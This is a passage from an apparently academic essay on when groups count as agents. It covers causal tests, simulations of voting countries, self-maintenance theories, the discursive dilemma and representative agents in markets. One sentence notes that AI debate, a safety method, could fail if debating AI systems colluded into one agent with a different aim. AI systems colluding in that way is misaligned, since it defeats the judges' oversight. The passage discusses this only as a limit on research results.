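Jørgensen and colleagues also give three conditions that together rule out a collective agent. The first is that the mechanisms of the parts are fixed, so that none of them changes when mechanisms elsewhere in the model change. The others are that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction and that translating the inputs on which the supposed agent acts loses no information. When all three hold, the supposed agent never adapts its policy either, so it isn't an agent in any interesting sense.

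The proof compares any two situations that the supposed agent might face. Because the abstraction is strong, each situation results from some intervention on the detailed model. The parts' mechanisms are fixed, so the parts respond to their inputs by the same rules in both situations. Translating their responses therefore gives the same policy in both.

The condition about inputs is necessary because lumping inputs together can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a sorting machine might always accept red balls and always reject blue ones. If an analyst records only that each ball was coloured, not which colour it was, and the share of red balls drops from 90% to 10%, the machine will seem to have become much stricter about coloured balls.

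Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind will help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent with a different aim. This first result will be of limited help there, because it applies only to parts that never adapt, and a good debater has to adapt to its opponent.

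### Countries as agents

To show that collective agency can be a matter of degree, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c gets the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2,$$

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. Pollution at home brings benefits that level off, and the world total does harm. The researchers then lowered the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels.

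They compared three voting systems. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country adopts the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the median citizen's preferred level wins. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting system | Change in error | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents |
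|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The errors are averages over 500 new interventions, added up over the five countries.

We can check the first result without a simulation. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, and its coefficients are the sums of the a's, b's and d's. A country that maximizes this total behaves like one large citizen with those coefficients, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that the abstraction is exact in this case. The country also faces a kind of trade-off that the boxed mice never did, because it picks a level that some citizens dislike in order to benefit others more.

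The median result is harder to interpret. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that held before the intervention, so it is easy to beat. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't compare their model with one that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' tastes without attributing aims to countries.

Such a comparison is important because the agent model can fit almost anything. It predicts that

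$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c\,Q,$$

where α_c stands for the country's taste for pollution and δ_c for its sensitivity to the world total. The researchers estimated δ_c first and then trained a neural network to work out all five α's from the changes in all 1,000 citizens' tastes. But for any five pollution levels whatever, setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) makes the formula produce them. A flexible enough network could therefore succeed with countries that had no aims, provided that their pollution depended smoothly on their citizens' tastes.

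The failure under a random dictator is also ambiguous, because the simulation doesn't separate the lack of a stable aim from ordinary unpredictability. The country may lack a stable aim, since a different citizen's aim governs it after each draw. But the outcome also depends on a lottery, which no model can predict from tastes alone, and both errors in that row are large.

A better test would change tastes in one country only and see whether the others respond as their supposed aims require. The researchers ran interventions that left a country's own citizens alone, but they used the results to estimate δ_c and don't report how well the agent model predicted the responses. They present the work as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism, and it serves that purpose well.

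### Aims that fit everything

If any utility function is allowed, then everything is an agent. For example, whatever a rock does is optimal under a constant utility function, because that function assigns the same value to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this but reply that a constant utility function makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. The rock has the same policy in every setting, so the definition excludes it. This definition is close to the idea behind Kenton and colleagues' test.

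The condition excludes things that never adapt, but it doesn't exclude constant utilities. For example, if the climate becomes stormier, floods cut a river's channel deeper, and the same amount of rain then raises the river less. The river's "policy", which is how high it rises after a given amount of rain, has changed in response to a change elsewhere. A constant utility function fits the river as well as it fits the rock, so the river is a non-trivial agent if the definition is read literally.

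The two earlier tests can close this gap. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the channel would still deepen if every effect of the river's height were removed, so the river is not adapting for the sake of those effects. MacDermott and colleagues' measure always gives a constant utility a score of zero, because such a utility predicts no better than chance. Someone who calls a group an agent should therefore show that the group adapts and that a nontrivial aim predicts how it does so.

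A system can still be credited with a tailor-made aim, such as the circuit's aim of keeping whatever parity it has. MacDermott and colleagues define the aim over outcomes and leave out the system's own actions. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions. Both remedies help, but someone still has to choose the outcomes or the penalty.

### Who chooses the frame

Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

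For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of the agent or part of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on which causal variables we include, and they quote Kenton and colleagues, who say the same of their own method. For goals, they give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. We can say that this is its goal, and we need some further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless.

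Their argument about adaptation applies directly to language models. A program that always gives the same output for the same input follows a fixed rule, but its output can change when its input does. Suppose a language-model agent guesses lower after reading that its last guess was too high. Whether it has adapted depends on how we describe the transcript. If we count the whole transcript as input, the agent has applied one unchanging rule, but if we count it as the agent's memory, the agent's policy has changed.

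Dependence on a frame doesn't by itself make agency a matter of opinion, though the title of Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard's paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), suggests that it does. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but anyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, two analysts who agree on the variables, interventions and candidate aims should get the same result from Kenton and colleagues' test.

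Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. This seems too strong, since they also suggest that we could choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett. By that standard, a frame in which a rock has the goal of rolling downhill is poor, because it adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. They admit that they don't yet have a formal definition of a frame, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible.

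The dependence on the choice of model is less of a problem for groups than it sounds, because this approach allows agents at several levels at once. The actor and the critic are two agents in one model and one agent in another, and both models are correct. On Albantakis's account, by contrast, a group and its member can't both be entities.

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object instead that predicting a system from the outside doesn't explain how it works. They want a theory of the mechanism by which an agent starts an action. They regard goal-directedness as only the first of four levels of agency, below switching goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense that matters for free will. A group could pass every test described so far while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it, so the tests don't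 show that it generates its own goals. But a group that fails them doesn't reach even the first level. Ohmura and colleagues also criticize emergence scores, and cite work by both Hoel and Rosas when they warn against confusing information with causation.

### A turbulent fluid

A positive emergence score would not be surprising in a turbulent fluid, but there is no sign that the fluid adapts to bring about an outcome. If an engineer installed a sensor that shut a valve whenever the current got too fast, the fluid would not learn to slow down to keep the valve open, however often the valve shut. Narrowing the pipe changes the flow a great deal, but the parcels of fluid still follow the same physical laws. Kenton and colleagues use such laws as their standard example of mechanisms that stay fixed when others change.

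The parts of the fluid have fixed mechanisms, so the result that rules out collective agents almost applies to eddies. It doesn't fully apply because describing a fluid by its eddies averages over many parcels and so loses information about the inputs. We would have to repeat the valve experiment and look for adaptation in the eddies themselves, but there is little doubt that we would find none.

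Water can still look purposeful. A stream runs around rocks on its way to the sea, and we can predict much of its course by assuming it aims to get there. But if it runs into a hollow, it stays there until the hollow fills, even if the ground just beyond the rim is far lower. We would predict this from the rule that water flows downhill from wherever it is, but not from an aim of reaching the sea.

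An emergence score can't replace these tests, because a system that isn't goal-directed can score high and a goal-directed one can score zero. The circuit's panel scores 0.531 bits but never adapts. The actor and the critic adapt perfectly, but while the rewards stay the same, the critic's ratings and the actor's choice don't vary, so they carry no information and the practical criterion gives zero.

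Even a positive score does not show whether a group is pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. Suppose the three voters have kept the green light on in nine rounds out of ten, and the experimenter rewires it, with their knowledge, so that it comes on when the number of yes votes is odd instead of even. A group that wants the light on will switch to odd numbers, while a group that was producing even numbers out of habit will carry on as before. Both groups still score 0.112 bits, because relabelling the states leaves the score unchanged, so only the change in how they vote distinguishes them.

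## Self-maintenance as a further condition

Voters who switch to odd numbers to keep a light on are pursuing a goal, but the experimenter may have given it to them. We can't tell whose goal it is by watching them, because a caretaker and an owner may look after a house in the same way. One tradition in biology and philosophy holds that an agent's goals must be its own, and that they are its own when the agent's continued existence depends on what it does.

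Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) explain the appeal of this view in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. An economist who models a trader usually assigns the trader a goal, such as profit, and then asks which information would help to reach it. Because the goal comes from the economist, the information is meaningful to the economist but not necessarily to the trader. But a bacterium swimming towards food will die if it finds none, whatever anyone takes its goal to be, so no observer has to supply the goal of staying alive.

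### Three conditions

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this view into a definition in 2009, and Barandiaran (2025) restates it in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*. The definition has three conditions, which he considers individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

The first condition is individuality, which on this view means that the system separates itself from its surroundings by its own activity. The second is asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A sand dune moved by the wind doesn't meet this condition. The third is normativity, which means that the system regulates those interactions by a goal or norm, so that they can go well or badly for it. A Parkinson's tremor originates inside the person, but it isn't an action, because it serves none of the person's goals.

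The circuit's panel of lamps does poorly on the self-maintenance condition. We decided to treat the lamps and the circuit as one thing, and the panel is no better or worse off whether the pattern is even or odd.

### The protocell

Barandiaran distinguishes structural from organizational emergence and argues that agency arises only from the organizational kind. In structural emergence, many components under the right conditions produce a regular pattern, as in crystals, traffic jams and flocks. His example of a flock is Reynolds's model, which scored well on the practical criterion. In organizational emergence, different parts do different jobs that together keep the whole going, as in organisms, ecosystems and human organizations. He accepts that some things, such as large thunderstorms, fall in between.

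His simplest example of an agent is a protocell, a hypothetical forerunner of the living cell. It runs on three reactions:

$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A.$$

Molecule A turns into B and some waste, W. B turns into C and a membrane molecule, M. C then combines with food, F, to make two new molecules of A, which restart the cycle. The M molecules form a membrane that holds the other molecules together and limits how fast food enters and waste leaves.

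Each part now has a standard to meet. B has to yield membrane molecules fast enough to replace those that decay, or the cell falls apart. The membrane has to admit food slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but fast enough that the cycle doesn't run down. These standards follow from what the other parts need if the cell is to last, and nobody outside the cell chose them. The cell begins to act when it adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings to meet these standards, for example by controlling its intake or, more obviously, by moving to where there is more food.

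The loop of reactions thus makes the protocell a single thing and determines what is good or bad for it. An emergence score wouldn't necessarily reflect either fact. For example, if the concentrations inside the cell stayed perfectly constant, the practical criterion would be zero.

There is some evidence that emergence and self-maintenance can occur together. In *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) simulated 100 assemblies of molecules that grow by taking in more molecules and split at a certain size. Some assemblies settle into a composition that recurs from one generation to the next, which counts as self-replication in this model. The emergence score was positively correlated with self-replication in 73 of the 100 runs, and significantly so in 54.

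The researchers then intervened after every split, adding or removing whichever molecule would raise the score most. The recurring compositions lasted longer and varied less than in runs without interference, although they weren't significantly more common overall. Lowering the score as far as possible made them rarer, shorter-lived, less consistent and slower to appear. Comparing these results with runs that used random additions and removals would show how much of the damage came from interference alone, but interference alone would hardly explain the gain in persistence. So in this model, changes that raise the score also help a pattern to last. This is a reason to expect some self-maintaining systems to score high, but it gives little reason to infer self-maintenance from a high score, since the panel scores high without maintaining anything.

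### Scrambling the surroundings

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a measure of whether a system uses information about its surroundings to keep itself in existence. The analyst first divides the world into a system and an environment, picks a length of time, and specifies which combinations of system and environment states are likely at the start. The analyst also needs a viability function, which measures the degree to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's states, because a living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take.

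The next step is to scramble. The analyst keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random, which destroys any correlation between them. Both versions then run forward under the same dynamics, and the analyst compares the results:

$$\text{value of information} = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}},$$

where V is the viability at the end of the chosen time. If the systems persist less well after the scrambling, the correlations were helping to keep them in existence. The value can be negative, for instance for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

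Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we move each bird to a randomly chosen forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places, and it is more likely to die within the year. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster. The bird's information about its surroundings therefore helps it survive, unlike any information a rock carries about its field.

Most systems also carry information that makes no difference to their survival. To remove it, the analyst scrambles only some distinctions and looks for the most that can go without any loss of viability. The information left over is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic information. In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle knowing which one. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The agent can eat from one place away, so it reaches food in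 any of the three middle places at once and doesn't need to tell them apart. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between:

$$2 \times 0.2 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} + 0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} = 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. If we scramble all the information, the agent heads for a random place, and under the model's rules, in 24% of cases it never gets within reach of the food.

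*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the test to simulated foragers by making their sensors gradually less reliable. At first this hardly affects how long they live, but beyond a threshold, every further loss of information shortens their lives.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. An emergence score can't replace this measure, because synergy about a system's future may have nothing to do with its survival. The circuit's panel has 0.531 bits of synergy, but we can move it from room to room without affecting it. Now suppose three foragers always travel and eat together and share the same memory of where food is. Like the three parts in perfect unison, they have no synergy, yet they would often starve if we moved them somewhere with food in different places.

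Moving a whole group to new surroundings tests its information about the outside world, and three people who merely share a map could pass. A variant that scrambles the correlations among a system's own parts may be more useful for groups. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention this variant but don't develop it. If we swapped workers between ant colonies, for instance, their scents would no longer match their new nestmates', and the resulting fights would damage the colonies. Swapping members among groups of agents that guess numbers without any contact would change nothing.

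The choice of viability function matters a great deal. Entropy, like mutual information, doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. This causes few problems with animals, because a dead animal decays into disorder. But if someone switches off the server that runs ten AI agents and wipes its memory to zeros, the memory has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero and the group counts as maximally viable even though it no longer exists.

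Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state. They discuss instead using the probability that the system is in a state where it can keep going, which requires the analyst to say which states those are. They concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, just as the economist chooses the trader's goal, but argue that survival is a less arbitrary choice because almost any other goal requires it. They also think scientists may be able to derive the function from the system's own dynamics.

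### Gliders, flames and hurricanes

The limits of survival have since been derived from a system's own dynamics for the glider in the Game of Life. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, has studied this pattern since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). "Autopoiesis" means self-production. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word for a network of processes that makes the components it depends on and sets its own boundary.

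A glider is a small pattern in the Game of Life that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. The cells that are on at one step produce the next step's pattern only if the cells around them are off. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, therefore counts those off cells as part of the glider. The off cells form a kind of boundary, which the pattern helps to maintain by keeping them off.

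He then tried every possible arrangement of the 24 cells just outside that boundary, nearly 17 million in all. The glider alternates between two shapes, and 99.57% of the arrangements destroy it in one shape and 99.87% in the other. The rest either have no effect or change the glider into another of its 16 configurations, which can send it in a new direction.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) derive these limits of survival from the glider's organization. They describe the glider as 352 small processes, trace how these depend on one another, and use this to work out which surroundings the glider can survive. They call such limits intrinsic, whereas modelers usually declare a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a level the programmer chose. A glider can have intrinsic limits because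 it is made of something more basic, a grid of cells, and can dissolve into it. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, count this capacity to dissolve as one of three kinds of fragility and use the glider to illustrate all three.

So the glider has a good claim to individuality, the first of the three conditions. It has some claim to the second, since it travels across an empty grid without anything pushing it. It fails the third because it does nothing to make its own survival more likely. When something touches a glider, the rules of the grid determine whether it survives. It doesn't turn away from a region where it would break up, and if a change of course saves it, that happens by chance.

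According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that even a block is autopoietic, or self-producing. A block is a square of four cells that are on. Each has the other three as neighbours, so each stays on, and no cell outside the square has the three neighbours it would need to turn on. A block does nothing except keep itself in existence this way, so if it counts as self-producing, self-production can't be enough for agency.

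Flames and hurricanes keep themselves going. The heat of a candle flame vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane draws up the warm, moist air that drives it. But when the wax runs out, the flame has no way to get more. Barandiaran makes the same point about tornadoes, which vanish when the weather changes because they can't control the conditions they depend on.

The scrambling test mostly gives the same result. If we swap hurricanes between different parts of a warm ocean, Kolchinsky and Wolpert expect them to be about as strong an hour later, so the information has little value for them. But this result depends on which storms and surroundings we include. If we also included winter storms, which get their energy from the contrast between cold and warm air, swapping them with hurricanes would end many of both early over the following days. The test would then count the information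 as valuable, even though no storm had sensed anything or changed course to survive. The same could happen with gliders on a crowded grid. The surviving gliders are mostly those with empty space around them, and random new surroundings would destroy nearly all of them. After a positive result, we therefore still need to check whether the system picked up the information and acted on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a version of the test for information that a system acquires over time, which comes closer to checking this.

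### Finding the boundary

The scrambling test takes the division between system and environment as given, although its inventors suggest one could search for the division that yields the most semantic information. For a group of AI agents, that division is one of the things in dispute. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018) tested whether Φ, the measure of integration that Albantakis applied to her animats, can be used to find this division for a very simple agent.

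*Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* describes a model with three on-off units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which influences the environment. A direct link from the motor to the sensor also lets the agent affect its own input. The study varied the strength of this link and compared Φ for the sensor and motor together with Φ for all three units.

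When the link was weak, the three units together had the higher Φ, so by this measure the environment was part of the individual. When it was strong, the sensor and motor had the higher Φ, but the sensor then responded mainly to the motor and barely to the environment. In a narrow range between these, the boundary of the individual shifted back and forth from moment to moment. Aguilera and colleagues propose that this shifting is the sign of agency, because the agent is opening and closing its loop with the environment.

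They tested the idea on agents evolved to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light occasionally moved from one to the other. For most strengths of coupling between agent and environment, the majority of the best agents showed no such movement. The movement was common only around one strength, where the researchers suspect the task was just becoming possible. Agents could therefore do as well as the task allowed without showing the proposed sign of agency. The study bears on the first two conditions but not on the third, because nothing in the model can cease to exist and the researchers chose the goal of staying in the light.

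The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle uses a less demanding kind of boundary, the Markov blanket, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on probability. Once you know the state of the variables in a blanket, you can learn nothing more about the variables inside it from those outside. The standard example is a cell's membrane, because the inside and outside of the cell affect each other only through it. Friston argues that anything that keeps such a blanket over time will behave as if it were predicting its own sensations and acting to make the predictions come true. On a strong reading, this means that anything with a lasting statistical boundary is a self-maintaining agent.

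Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticized this step in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish Pearl's blankets, which are part of a model and help the modeller decide which variables to ignore, from Friston's, which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and the world. In their view, the mathematics supports only the first kind, and reading a blanket as a physical boundary requires further philosophical assumptions.

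The clerk's lamps illustrate the problem. If we know whether his note reads "even" or "odd", knowing which lamps are lit now gives us no further information about which will be lit a minute later. The note is therefore the Markov blanket of the present lamps, though it isn't a physical boundary around them. If we add the clerk's choice of pattern to the model, as a step between the note and the lamps, that choice becomes the blanket instead, even though the lamps themselves haven't changed.

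Blankets are also very common in software. Riedl's agents affect the rest of the game only through their guesses, and the game affects them only through its feedback. Guesses and feedback therefore form a blanket around the ten agents, but each agent has one too, and so does a pocket calculator, with its keys and display. A defender could reply that only some things with blankets are agents, namely those that act through the blanket to preserve it. That is reasonable, but it distinguishes agents by their self-maintenance, so a statistical boundary isn't enough.

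### Borrowed goals

A company set up to build one bridge closes down when the bridge is finished. The international campaign against smallpox was no longer needed once it had eradicated the disease. Neither was trying to keep itself in existence. A group of AI agents might likewise solve a problem together without doing anything to keep itself running. If these groups have goals, self-maintenance can't be a requirement for having them.

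Defenders of the self-maintenance requirement can reply that the goals come from outside the system. Maturana and Varela contrasted self-producing systems with allopoietic ones, which make something other than themselves. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which makes cars rather than more factories and whose function comes from outside it. Barandiaran similarly doesn't treat robots as a starting point for explaining agency, because people have to design and maintain them, even though they can turn energy into changes in the world.

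On this reply, the smallpox campaign's goal belonged to the governments and people who ran it. The reply doesn't count against the agency of firms in general, since many firms replace staff who leave, earn the money to pay their workers, and fail if they stop. Barandiaran lists human organizations among the systems whose parts sustain the whole, and says that we are sometimes right to attribute agency to governments.

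A goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. A gardener who trims a hedge to the shape a client wants is still an agent, but he also has his own reasons for taking the job, such as earning a living. A group that guesses numbers has no such reason to adopt the experimenter's target, because the next round starts anyway if it misses and the program ends if it hits.

We could make a group earn the fees for its own server and shut it down if it couldn't pay. The group would then have something to lose and would look more like a living thing, but in Beer and colleagues' terms the limit would be extrinsic, because someone else wrote the rule and enforces it. A protocell that runs out of food falls apart on its own. The contrast is less sharp for organizations, because courts and creditors close failed firms too.

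A harder problem for the requirement is that people sometimes die for a cause, so survival can't be the source of every goal that is someone's own. Barandiaran doesn't claim that it is, and points to a further account for goals of movement and perception that don't come from metabolism. But if an agent's goals can also come from keeping up a habit or a way of life, the requirement no longer excludes programs so easily. Ten AI agents might develop a division of labour that survives changes of membership. An experimenter could test for this by replacing one of them halfway through with a copy that knows nothing of the earlier rounds. If the other nine brought the newcomer into its predecessor's role, the group would be maintaining something of its own, even though it still depended on people for electricity.

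## Shared beliefs, aims and consistency as a further condition

A group that trains its newcomers may last for years and still approve a plan one day and reject it the next. Philosophers who study courts, political parties and companies therefore ask whether a group has a single set of views and aims that is consistent enough to act on.

The best-known account is List and Pettit's *Group agency* (2011), which argues that some groups are agents over and above the individuals in them. On their definition, an agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that motivate it (its desires or goals), and the capacity to process both and act on them. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives the example of going to the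 kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there.

The conditions concern only what the states do, so a group can meet them without a brain of its own. But the states must also fit together, a requirement that Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls rational unity. A system that believes p and learns that p implies q must either come to believe q or give up one of those beliefs. A system that wants something and believes an action will bring it about must, other things being equal, tend to take that action. Pettit requires this only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions.

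One might expect a group to get rational unity for free if every member is consistent and votes honestly. It doesn't.

### Three judges

Three judges must decide whether a defendant has to pay for an injury. By law, he is liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he owed the injured person a duty of care. The judges vote as follows.

| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
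|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of two judges accepts each premise, but only judge C accepts both, so a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court therefore contradicts itself, even though each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own findings.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from premises to conclusions. It can also arise when either of two premises is enough for the conclusion. For example, if a retrial is due when there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession, one of three judges may find only the first, another only the second, and the third neither. A majority then supports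 a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground for it.

The pattern isn't especially rare. If each of three judges is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the premises, the court contradicts itself in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4%. As the number of such judges grows, the figure approaches 25%.

Changing the majority rule doesn't prevent contradictions, as long as the court decides each question by counting votes, uses the same rule for every question, and always takes a side. Consider three statements: the negligence caused the harm, there was a duty of care, and the first two statements are not both true. Each has the support of exactly two judges, so the rule must treat all three alike. The court contradicts itself if it accepts them all, and also if it rejects them all, because rejecting the third means holding that the first two are both true. Pettit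 mentions an impossibility theorem he and List developed on this subject.

### Restoring consistency

The court has to give up one of those three features. It can stop treating all questions alike by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from the results. This premise-centred procedure makes the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or the court can keep the majority's verdict and overrule the majority on one of the premises, for instance by finding that the negligence didn't cause the harm. It could also require unanimity, but then it would often reach no decision. Letting judge C decide everything would guarantee consistency too, but the court's views would just be hers.

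Groups that never vote on premises face the dilemma over time. In Pettit's example, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Member A wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending, B wants to pay for other spending by cutting defence, and C wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Majorities therefore oppose higher taxes, favour more defence spending and favour more spending elsewhere. Pettit thinks a party that adopted all three policies would become a laughing-stock, and that parties will therefore usually let their earlier decisions settle later ones and only occasionally revoke them.

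So the party's policy depends on the order of its meetings. If the members had voted on other spending in June and defence in September, they would have committed the party to the opposite budget while holding the same opinions. Someone who knew every member's present opinions would still have to check the minutes to learn the party's policy.

A group's view can even conflict with the view of every member. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each premise, so under the premise-centred procedure the group accepts the sacrifice. Pettit points out that the chairperson can then announce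 that the group intends to forgo the rise before any member intends it. The members form their intentions to go along with the decision afterwards, partly because of it.

The members' votes and their acceptance of the procedure fully determine what the group decides. List calls this dependence holistic, meaning that the group's view on a question may depend on its members' views on other questions too. The parity of the lamps also depends on the whole panel, but it isn't a view about anything. The workers' group has a view about pay, which may be mistaken and which its members may dispute.

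### Votes that depend on one another

A court can have a high emergence score and no rational unity at all. Suppose three judges hear a series of cases. In every case, one votes like A in the table above, one like B and one like C, but they keep swapping roles. Their votes are about as interdependent as differing votes can be, because any two determine the third. If all six ways of assigning the roles are equally common, the total correlation is 3 × 1.585 − 2.585 = 2.17 bits, slightly more than for three parts that always copy one another.

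The judge clockwise from the one who votes like A votes like either B or C. Suppose this order persists from one case to the next with probability 0.9, and the seat of the judge who votes like A is chosen at random each time. Whichever way a judge votes, the two orders are equally likely, so no single judge's votes help to predict the next order. The practical criterion therefore gives 0.531 bits, the same as for the parity of the lamps, even though the majority contradicts itself in every case.

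If the court then adopts the premise-centred procedure and the judges go on voting as before, the court never contradicts itself, but the score is still 0.531 bits because the votes haven't changed. Three judges who always voted alike would also form a consistent court, but their votes would have no synergy.

Even if these judges had shared intentions and not merely correlated votes, that would not be enough to make them an agent on Pettit's view. On Michael Bratman's analysis, as Pettit summarizes it, you and I share an intention to do something if each of us intends that we do it, each intends this because both of us do, and all of this is common knowledge between us. Pettit accepts that such mutual awareness may be part of what gives a group its aims. But a group could have it and still adopt whatever opinion most members vote for that day, in which case it would contradict itself sooner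 or later. List also denies that joint action is enough. He thinks that when workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the agents are still the individuals.

### Markets

Markets are a harder case, because economists routinely write as if a market had preferences. Many of their models replace millions of consumers with one "representative agent" whose choices are supposed to match the consumers' combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified even if every consumer is perfectly rational.

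His main evidence is a set of results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu. Each consumer starts with some goods and has well-behaved preferences. At given prices, we take what she wants to consume and subtract what she already owns. Adding this up over all consumers gives the market's excess demand Z(p), where p is the list of prices. Individual rationality guarantees that Z changes continuously with prices and that

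$$p \cdot Z(p) = 0, \qquad Z(\lambda p) = Z(p) \ \text{ for any } \lambda > 0.$$

The first equation means that the things people want to buy are worth as much as the things they want to sell. The second means that only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that nothing else is guaranteed. As long as no price gets too close to zero, any function with these properties describes the excess demand of some set of rational consumers.

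In particular, the total need not satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing x when y was affordable and then choosing y when x was affordable. Suppose, for example, that Ann owns 18 apples and always eats four apples with each loaf of bread, while Ben owns 18 loaves and always eats four loaves with each apple.

| Price of an apple, of a loaf | Ann wants | Ben wants | Total |
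|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 16 apples, 4 loaves | 3 apples, 12 loaves | 19 apples, 16 loaves |
| 1, 2 | 12 apples, 3 loaves | 4 apples, 16 loaves | 16 apples, 19 loaves |

Ann and Ben together have 54 to spend at either set of prices. At each set, what they would buy together at the other prices costs only 51, so a single buyer with stable tastes could not have made both choices. Each of them is consistent, but Ann is the one who likes apples, and high apple prices make her richer.

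If Ann and Ben always had equal incomes, the problem would disappear. Together they would want 16.5 apples and 21 loaves when apples were expensive, and 21 apples and 16.5 loaves when loaves were expensive, as a sensible single buyer might. Kirman lists a fixed distribution of income among the special assumptions that make a representative agent possible, provided that each person's spending pattern doesn't change with income. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, also find that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on those preferences.

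So some markets do behave like one rational buyer, and the theorem leaves open whether any market is an agent. It shows only that we can't infer a consistent market from consistent traders, or from the synergy that researchers have measured between financial markets. Passing the test isn't enough to make a group an agent, since Ann and Ben would pass it with equal incomes even if they had never met.

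Kirman adds that a representative agent can prefer the first of two situations when everyone it represents prefers the second. The workers likewise all opposed the pay sacrifice, but they had agreed to a procedure whose result commits them to giving up the money. An economist works out the representative's preference from the totals, and nobody in the market has any reason to act on it.

### List on artificial intelligence

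List compares organized groups to AI systems, since both can be goal-directed agents that aren't individual human beings. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. He expects the boundaries between biological, electronic and social hardware to blur. A group of AI programs would already blur them, since its members are electronic but their organization is social.

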